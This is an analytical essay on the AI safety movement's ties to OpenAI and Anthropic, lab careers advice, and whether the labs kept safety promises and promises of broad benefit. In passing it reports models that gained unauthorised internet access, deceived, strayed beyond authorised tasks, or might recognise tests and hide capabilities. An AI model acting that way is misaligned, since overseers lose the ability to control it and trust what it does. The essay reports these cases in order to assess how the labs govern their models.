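Musk and Altman had both warned about AI before they started OpenAI in December 2015. Torres quotes Musk calling AGI "far more dangerous than nukes" and Altman, in a 2015 blog post, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They founded a lab anyway, partly because they distrusted Google.

Whether this counts as the safety movement founding OpenAI depends on who counts as a member. If public advocacy is enough, Musk and Altman both belonged in 2015. If members must have come up through the rationalist community or EA, Musk probably did not belong, and Altman is a doubtful case. Torres cites a magazine article that says Altman once embraced EA, and a newspaper profile that calls him a product of the online community that worried about AI.

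In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He was partly teasing a man who had become one of the industry's fiercest opponents, so the remark is weak evidence of how much Yudkowsky mattered.

Inspiring a company is also the weakest form of involvement. People who warn of a danger are not usually to blame if a reader decides to build the dangerous thing. Yudkowsky's case is less simple because he did more than warn. In 2001 he started a mailing list whose advertised topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", and he helped DeepMind's founders meet an investor. But he did not found or run OpenAI, and by 2023 he wanted an international treaty to halt AGI research.

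The movement's most deliberate involvement in OpenAI came through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to EA that spends mostly Moskovitz's fortune. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, saying it expected the benefit to come mainly from the partnership rather than the money. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that the grant had secured a board seat for a few years, so that his organisation could help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time.

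Karnofsky knew that some people thought OpenAI had done more harm than good by contributing to AI progress and hype. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought other considerations mattered too, and he credited OpenAI with setting some important precedents. The grant is easier to assess than an ordinary research donation because, if its purpose was to influence governance, it succeeded only if the board seat led OpenAI to govern itself better than it otherwise would have.

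Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a small share of OpenAI's funding. The founders and their backers had announced pledges of $1 billion at the launch, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2024. But Open Philanthropy also lent OpenAI its reputation among people worried about AI, some of whom had been sceptical.

Staffing was probably the more important contribution. Dario Amodei, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, also co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, was first author on a 2017 paper with Amodei and others about training AI systems from human preferences.

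Safety research was hard to separate from work on more capable models. In *Empire of AI*, her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes how Amodei's group used human feedback to teach a simulated agent to do backflips. Amodei then wanted to try the technique on a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. The first GPT was too limited, so he and other safety researchers worked with its developer, Alec Radford, to train progressively larger models. Hao reports that Amodei later argued for scaling up as fast as possible while delaying release.

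These researchers were therefore partly responsible for the project itself, as well as for its safety work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, was also keen to test whether much larger models would work, and Altman and Greg Brockman backed the plan for their own reasons.

### Anthropic

Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first big funding round that May, it listed its team's earlier research, including work on AI accidents and human feedback, but also GPT-3 and the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably. Investors could see that the team had experience making models more capable as well as studying their dangers.

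Hao accepts that the founders left OpenAI over safety but thinks they also wanted more control over how AI developed. Several of them had complained that Altman let dissenters believe they had a say until it was too late to change course. They also felt they had to leave soon. One told Hao that the scaling laws implied that training a frontier model would keep getting more expensive, so a new competitor had limited time to start.

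Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million. Tallinn led it, and the other investors Anthropic named included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a grant-maker since renamed Polaris Ventures), and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who did not come from the safety movement. The company did not say how much each person invested. Torres writes that Tallinn "donated $25 million", but this was an investment round, in which backers receive a stake in the company. That matters to the charge against him, because an investor who fears a race between AI companies also stands to profit from one of them.

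Anthropic told these investors that it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" to develop large AI systems that people could steer and interpret. Amodei said the company expected to focus on research "in the immediate term". That phrase may help explain why some early supporters expected Anthropic to be slow to sell products, although it set no lasting limit.

A second round in 2022 raised $580 million, including $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then one of EA's best-known donors. Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

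FTX alone provided about 71% of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. But FTX's shares carried no votes, so Bankman-Fried had less formal power at Anthropic than Open Philanthropy had obtained at OpenAI for $30 million. Funding totals are therefore a poor measure of who controlled the labs, but a better guide to who made them possible at the start. By that measure, people connected with EA were indispensable to Anthropic as it actually developed, though this does not show whether other investors would have replaced them.

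Their share shrank quickly once large companies began investing. By the end of 2024 Amazon had invested $8 billion, more than eleven times the first two rounds combined.

The movement mostly welcomed Anthropic at first, and prominent figures encouraged engineers to apply. The best-documented objections came later, when the company was already competing with OpenAI. Many of them were about the movement's continued help with recruitment.

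### Jobs and careers advice

Much of that help came from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that grew out of EA. Its part in staffing the labs is indirect. It publishes guidance and runs a job board, but the labs choose whom to hire, and many of their employees would have applied anyway.

In June 2023 its advice was fairly favourable. *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety" and said that many of their jobs were probably among the most impactful in the world. The organisation declined to say which of the three was best. It also listed some lab jobs unrelated to safety. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original guidance, defended this in February 2024, saying that such a job could be the best career step for some readers.

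He was answering critics inside the movement. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* had criticised the job board for calling its positions "handpicked" and for not warning applicants about OpenAI's and Anthropic's past behaviour. It also argued that the short company descriptions made both labs look more careful than they had been. Others in the field told engineers never to work at a frontier lab in any role.

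After several safety researchers left OpenAI in spring 2024 and the public learned that the company had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, 80,000 Hours limited its OpenAI job listings to information security and direct safety work. Some people thought this was not enough. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, posted that July, accused OpenAI of manipulativeness and recklessness and urged EA organisations to stop giving it free resources. Its author would have preferred to drop Anthropic too, but thought that case was less clear.

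Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise work on existential safety. But he argued that listing a job did not endorse the employer, because someone can do good work at an organisation whose mission is wrong. Several people replied that readers would see an endorsement anyway. They had a point, because a general job site can disclaim responsibility for its advertisers more easily than one that people visit for its selection of jobs that do good. Barnes responded by changing the entry's description of OpenAI from a "leading" company to a "frontier" one and making clear that he was recommending only particular positions.

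A month later the organisation published a thorough revision of its guidance, now called *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). After surveying people it considered experts, it concluded that "it's complicated". It thought some safety, policy and security jobs might be among the best available for reducing risk, but the overwhelming majority of jobs, including those in sales and fundraising, seemed likely to speed up the development of dangerous systems. The organisation advised readers to avoid those jobs unless they trusted the company enough to "feel awesome" about it.

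The revised guidance also rejected the excuse that someone else will do the work if you refuse, which would make almost any lab job acceptable. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so turning it down probably leaves the company slightly worse off. High salaries and rapid hiring suggest that skilled people are in short supply. And if the work is harmful, you have an ordinary moral reason not to do it yourself, even if someone else will.

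Barnes later said that the job board does not post jobs that advance capabilities at any frontier company. At Anthropic, this leaves positions with at least some connection to safety or alignment. The restriction addresses the complaint that 80,000 Hours was recruiting for every part of the labs, but it cannot control what people do once they arrive. The organisation had heard of companies inviting applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles. Geoffrey Miller made a more basic objection to Barnes. He argued that if nobody can keep a superhuman AI aligned over the long term, safety research at the labs only makes them look responsible, and no filter on job titles would help.

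Money and family ties justify scrutiny of 80,000 Hours' advice, but they don't show that it was dishonest. When Karnofsky appeared on its podcast in 2023, 80,000 Hours disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its largest funder and that his wife was the president of Anthropic. He has since gone to work at Anthropic himself, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes. When 80,000 Hours tightened its advice in 2024, it was hardest on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. It had good independent reasons for this, and its new warnings about most lab jobs applied to Anthropic as well.

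In 2025 80,000 Hours shifted its strategy further towards reducing the risks from AI, calling the decision a bet that might not pay off. In July 2026 it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Barnes wrote in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that recent progress had created "an all-hands-on-deck situation". He announced no change to the rules for frontier labs. In March 2026 the guidance on working there was still "it's complicated".

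By 2026, 80,000 Hours was also appealing to people already inside the labs. *What should you do next?* tells employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples of how to use that influence include OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and won commitments from it, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's policy research and co-wrote a widely read forecast of where the race might lead.

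## Have the labs kept their promises of caution?

The labs have kept many modest promises of caution, but Anthropic has withdrawn the most demanding one. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building or releasing stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. It removed that promise in February 2026. Critics call this a broken promise. It could also be a case for immanent critique if the promise was self-defeating.

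### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet, so it wrote them in if-then form. If a model reached a certain capability, the company would have to put matching safeguards in place.

For example, Anthropic would test at least every three months whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and would try to leave a margin so that no model crossed the threshold between tests. Models below the threshold needed only the existing safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Above it, they needed ASL-3, which included filters to block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If ASL-3 was not ready, Anthropic had to delay the release or stop training stronger models until it was.

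Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more. The pause would therefore matter most for models whose safeguards nobody had yet specified.

Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had also hoped for a race to the top, in which rivals feel pressure to match one lab's higher safety standards. It had expected the evidence it gathered at each threshold to persuade governments to act before the safeguards became too difficult for one company to provide.

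Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always contained an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

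Some of Anthropic's staff presented the pause as much firmer than this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment they could not back out of. The pause was in a published policy, whereas the talk of staying behind the frontier reached early backers mostly through private conversations.

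### What Anthropic did while the promise was in force

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It says it applied the stricter safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic kept its promise despite some burden, but it described that burden as reasonable, so the case does not show what the company would have done if compliance had threatened its business.

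Other parts of the record are less impressive. Hubinger had told the same sceptic that Anthropic was committed to deciding, by the time it reached ASL-3, what conditions would halt scaling beyond that level. In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still described its higher levels as largely undefined. If Hubinger described the commitment correctly, Anthropic missed it.

Anthropic (2026) also admits to several lapses in the first year in its public history of the policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked standard techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, so they could have underestimated the danger. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for a delay of three days. It then lengthened the interval between tests to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the range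 of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. It called this a minor revision, but when a company relaxes a standard just as the standard takes effect, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company would have met the original one.

The most difficult threshold concerned AI that could do AI research. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, and two weeks later it abolished the threshold.

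### Version 3.0

Anthropic's new policy of 24 February 2026 dropped the promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group but moved a stricter security standard, meant to stop states from stealing model weights, into the second.

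It also added two kinds of document. In the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets itself public goals and grades its own progress, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it estimates the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misaligned models has eight main claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, a difficulty it had already described in 2023.

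Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also moved slowly. The higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach, since researchers at the think tank RAND had described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

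This last reason is weaker than it seems. Anthropic had promised to provide safeguards or to pause, and a company that cannot build the safeguards can still pause. Its defence therefore depends on the claim that a unilateral pause would do harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up its promise before anything forced it to choose between that promise and its place at the frontier.

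Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had not worked at Anthropic when it made the original promise, and according to Habryka, he had always treated it as weaker than many of his colleagues did. Mowshowitz reports Karnofsky's argument that nobody knows enough to choose binding rules wisely, so a lab that binds itself may later have to do something pointless or harmful. Karnofsky said things might be different if there were "strong and broad political will for treating AI like nuclear power". A reader, I.M.J. McInnis, replied that political will depends partly on what the labs tell the public, and that Amodei had opened many of his essays by dismissing a pause.

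Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would leave it behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would reward it for arguing that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they prefer. They also report that Anthropic admitted the old policy had created a bad incentive. The company had a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

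They worry that under the replacement, Anthropic could report that a risk is unacceptable and still justify a release, which would alarm people less than a pause. They also worry that other companies may copy the retreat without copying the Risk Reports, and that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework". If acting alone would hurt any company too much, they think Anthropic should also be campaigning harder for regulation than it has.

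Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, but he still holds the company responsible for making a promise that people relied on. He quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk, as saying that the promise let Anthropic dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict rules.

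Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded part of this. He said that much of the first version's text and many statements by staff, including his own, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, which showed poor judgement. He disputed the point about regulation, because the company had hoped that voluntary rules would become law. Thomas also disclosed that staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Outsiders therefore relied for about a year on a promise that people inside the company were already thinking of replacing.

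### The first test of the new policy

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, the company stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

The later versions also clarify the threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so models advance by a factor of 9. At double the pace, they would advance by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

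In November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model met the threshold. In an earlier amendment, it had acknowledged that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until after it happened.

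The old promise was meant for a situation close to this one. Under the earlier versions, crossing a threshold this high would probably have required Anthropic to have much stronger security or pause. Under the new one, it has to pursue goals such as ambitious security research and keeping records of all critical AI development. But Anthropic also declared the threshold crossed on the basis of a forecast, when it could have waited for proof. That supports Karnofsky's side, since a company is more likely to be candid when it has less to lose by it.

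Outsiders can check only some of this. METR, a non-profit evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling, from figures in the private version of the August report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

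According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said publishing it could speed up other developers. This reason is cautious and may well be sincere, but the redactions weaken the transparency that was supposed to make up for the lost pause.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's share filing that it would not slow down on its own. In the spring, he had promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at real cost.

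It is too early to hold him to that. A company that stops releasing models gives up sales, but it keeps its technical lead if it continues training them, and the 2023 promise also covered training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Even so, the company voluntarily did part of what it had stopped promising to do, at some cost.

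Anthropic has also met some of its smaller goals. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports building an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters. It wanted the system to match or beat all the outsiders it pays for finding such workarounds, and says it met this goal almost three months early.

### A broken promise or a self-defeating one?

Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause before that commitment came due. This did not violate the text of its policy, since the company had always said it might change the policy. Nor has anyone shown that Anthropic crossed a threshold without the required safeguards and carried on while the commitment was in force. But people who took jobs or softened their criticism because of the promise have a legitimate complaint, even though Anthropic had the right to amend its policy. A company that wants others to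 rely on its promises has to tell them how easily it can withdraw them.

An immanent critique would claim that the norm of pausing when safeguards lag caused its own violation. The best evidence for this is the incentive that Anthropic admitted to. A rule intended to make the company act on danger gave it a reason not to find any, and that reason grew stronger the more the company promised to do at a threshold. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold fits this pattern, but it fits honest uncertainty equally well, and Anthropic published its report on sabotage anyway. The incentive is well established, but its effect on any particular decision is not.

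Amodei describes another possible mechanism when he writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's success pushed its rivals to hurry, the company helped create the competition it later gave as its reason for not promising to pause. The history of its policy can't show whether this happened, because that depends on what the rivals would have done without Anthropic.

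Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about regulation suggests a third. If voluntary promises made strict laws seem less necessary, they contributed to the lack of regulation that made the promises hard to keep. However, California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic pioneered. But these rules mainly require companies to publish and manage their plans, and publishing a plan does not stop a rival from overtaking a lab that pauses.

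More sincere leaders might have faced the same problem, because the other two labs made similar exceptions. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that some of its measures were recommendations for the industry as a whole, and that it might adopt them only if others did. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The three labs have different leaders, so their shared situation explains the exceptions better than any one leader's character does.

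But a law that bound every frontier lab would remove the problem, so the norm is not self-defeating everywhere. The promise fails only when a company also insists on staying at the frontier while its rivals remain free to race. In 2023 Anthropic wanted both to keep the promise and to stay at the frontier, and it could have seen that these aims conflicted. Habryka, who thinks Anthropic should stop scaling, says the old policy was unworkable given the company's aims and that the company should never have published it. That seems right. Anthropic's worst mistake was to make a promise that sounded unconditional when it could keep it only under certain conditions.

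### OpenAI's Charter and its pauses

OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI, a clause OpenAI has never publicly invoked. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, and Anthropic's November announcement makes it more plausible that the last stage of the race is near. But OpenAI could deny that Anthropic qualifies, and some people who fear AI would agree. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), from the campaigning organisation Center for AI Safety, accuses Anthropic of recklessly trying to build AI that improves itself. A clause that applies only when a company judges its main competitor trustworthy was never likely to restrain anyone, so OpenAI's failure to invoke it is weak evidence of bad faith.

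OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is more informative. Former employees accuse it of failing to deliver computing power it had promised for safety research, but it also paused some work on its models twice within a few weeks. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the changes that followed. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

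OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

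These decisions count in OpenAI's favour, because it acted on its professed caution even though this delayed its work and probably cost it money. They also weaken the argument that a frontier lab cannot stop alone, because OpenAI halted its most important training for eleven days and was still one of the leading labs afterwards. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic's old policy could have required a pause that lasted until somebody invented the missing safeguards, and a lab that could survive many eleven-day pauses might not survive one of eleven months.

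OpenAI's pauses also came from decisions made at the time, and the September one followed a specific failure. Mowshowitz has more hope for this sort of action than for pledges about the future, and he gave Anthropic credit for standing by its principles in a confrontation with the US Department of War. The labs' record in 2026 mostly supports his view.

### Google DeepMind's late safety report

Google DeepMind promised less than its rivals at the start but later joined them in making public commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to be open about how it assessed and managed severe risks. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports its safety tests. Google called the release experimental. It published a short model card about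 three weeks later and more detail after that.

In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its word. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for safety reports, so Google could defend itself on the wording. That was a poor justification for its conduct, because a safety report published after a release comes too late for outsiders to use it to question the release, and calling a model experimental does not make it less dangerous to the people using it.

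Google's failure was small compared with Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, and Google could easily correct it. But it involved a promise to report, the kind Anthropic now relies on. If labs replace promises to stop with promises to report, it matters much more that their reports are timely and complete.

### Scoring the companies

Two projects have tried to measure the labs' conduct more systematically. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that sixteen companies had accepted, beginning in 2023. They turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it said. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17%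 and eleven of them scored zero.

The researchers scored the companies against their own promises, but they could score only what the companies had disclosed. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it would get zero, and there are good reasons not to publish security details. The low scores on model weight security therefore show that the public could not verify the promise, but not that eleven companies broke it.

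The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. For the December 2025 edition (another followed in summer 2026), a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, although several say they are building AGI.

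The index mostly measures companies against the panel's view of good practice, so a lab can get a low grade without having broken any promise. The Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, also campaigns. In November it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), about the company that had come top of its index a year earlier. The criticism is consistent with the ranking, because a C+ can be the highest grade any company received and still be a poor one for a company whose product might, by its own account, cause a catastrophe.

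## Have the labs kept their promises of broad benefit?

OpenAI no longer says that it is free of any need to make a profit, which was its most specific statement about money. Anthropic never said that about itself, and its founders have pledged to give away most of their shares while keeping control of the company. Both labs still say that AI should benefit humanity, but neither has said exactly what that would require.

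"Benefit" could mean that people get useful products, that they share in the profits, or that they have some say in what the companies do. A lab can provide one without the others. OpenAI, for example, lets anyone use a version of ChatGPT for free, but using it gives them no stake in the company and no vote on its directors. A critic who accuses a lab of breaking its promise first has to establish which kind of benefit it meant.

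### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

A US charity has to describe its mission in its annual tax return, and the IRS can use that description to judge whether the charity still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: benefit humanity "as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; spread the benefits widely and evenly; share plans openly |
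| 2018 | Dropped the sentence about working as part of a larger community and sharing its plans |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Made building general-purpose AI its own mission, where it had earlier wanted to help the world build safe AI |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced everything with one sentence: to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

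Most of the attention went to the removal of "safely" from the mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that every earlier return had contained the word. Her own list shows it only for 2022 and 2023, although all the earlier versions mentioned safe AI. The sentence that replaced them had already appeared in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, so OpenAI did not write it to please its latest investors. But the Charter follows that sentence with several commitments about safety, which the tax return leaves out.

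For broad benefit, the more important change is that OpenAI dropped its aim of distributing AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. If its shareholders became immensely rich and everyone else gained a little, all of humanity would have benefited, and OpenAI would have fulfilled its mission as now worded, but it could hardly call the distribution even. The words "as possible" made the old aim too loose for anyone to say exactly when OpenAI had broken it, but the aim did at least rule out some outcomes.

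OpenAI's tax returns up to 2023 included the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By then OpenAI had been running a business with outside investors for four years. Deleting the phrase made the tax return more honest because, although it may have been true of the charity on paper, it wasn't true of the organisation that trained the models.

### From charity to company

OpenAI has had three legal structures. It began as a nonprofit, which has no owners and cannot pay its earnings out to insiders. Donors to a nonprofit get no financial return, and this limited how much OpenAI could raise as its models became more expensive to develop.

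In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The company limited investors' returns, and the cap for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high makes no difference to an ordinarily successful company, but it matters if AGI produces wealth on a scale nobody has seen, which is what OpenAI's founders had in mind. The cap was probably the most exact promise OpenAI ever made about sharing the gains.

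Investors eventually wanted the cap on their returns removed. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024, the money would turn into debt unless the company restructured, Gioino reports. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The restructuring removed the caps and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the company, Microsoft with 27%, and employees and other investors with the rest.

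The foundation is probably better off under this arrangement if OpenAI does moderately well, because it owns a quarter of the company and so shares in all of its value. It is worse off if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, because it used to be entitled to everything above the caps on investors' returns. A warrant offsets some of this loss by giving the foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years.

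OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the company's shares but still appoints and removes its directors. Gioino's claim that the nonprofit "ceded" 74% of its control therefore confuses ownership with control. The foundation kept this power partly because of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. They supervise charities, and they set conditions for not opposing the restructuring. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop a model's release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to the arrangement.

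These terms answer much of the complaint made by Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed that the word "safely" was missing. He argued that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentioned it. A state official can enforce the new terms, so they protect safety better than a word in a tax return did. But almost the same people sat on both boards at the start, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The strict rule also covers only safety and security. When the directors decide how widely to share the gains from AI, they can weigh shareholders' interests, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

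OpenAI says that its "words and approach changed to serve the same goal", and that reaching the goal takes capital. The need for capital is hard to dispute, since Gioino puts Microsoft's investment alone at $13.8 billion and donors have never given an AI charity anything close to that. But OpenAI needed the money because it had decided it had to work at the frontier, and a charity that studied or criticised other people's models could have managed with far less.

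An immanent critique could argue that OpenAI's ideal helped cause its own violation. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI so that the technology would belong to the world. On this account, pursuing that aim made OpenAI depend on investors, who then required it to remove the limit on their profits. If so, more principled leaders might have done much the same. The rival explanation is that the people in charge wanted to get rich and used the cost of computing as an excuse. Both explanations could be partly true, and OpenAI's legal documents don't show how much each contributed.

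Musk preferred the second explanation. He sued OpenAI and Altman for abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given money, and sought $150 billion. A jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't establish that OpenAI kept its promises, because a donor can fail to prove particular legal claims even if a charity has changed course. Musk was also poorly placed to defend the original mission, since he owned a rival AI company and, in 2017 emails that OpenAI has published, had himself favoured turning to a for-profit structure.

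### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and was never a charity. Its stated purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, is about as vague as OpenAI's mission. Its promise is more specific about who chooses the directors.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders whose special share gives them votes but no claim on profits, chooses most of Anthropic's directors. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. That seems fair, but it may help with the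 promise of broad benefit, since someone who has worked on health in poor countries has had to think about who gets new technology.

The trust's power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can appoint and remove most of the directors, and offer advice.

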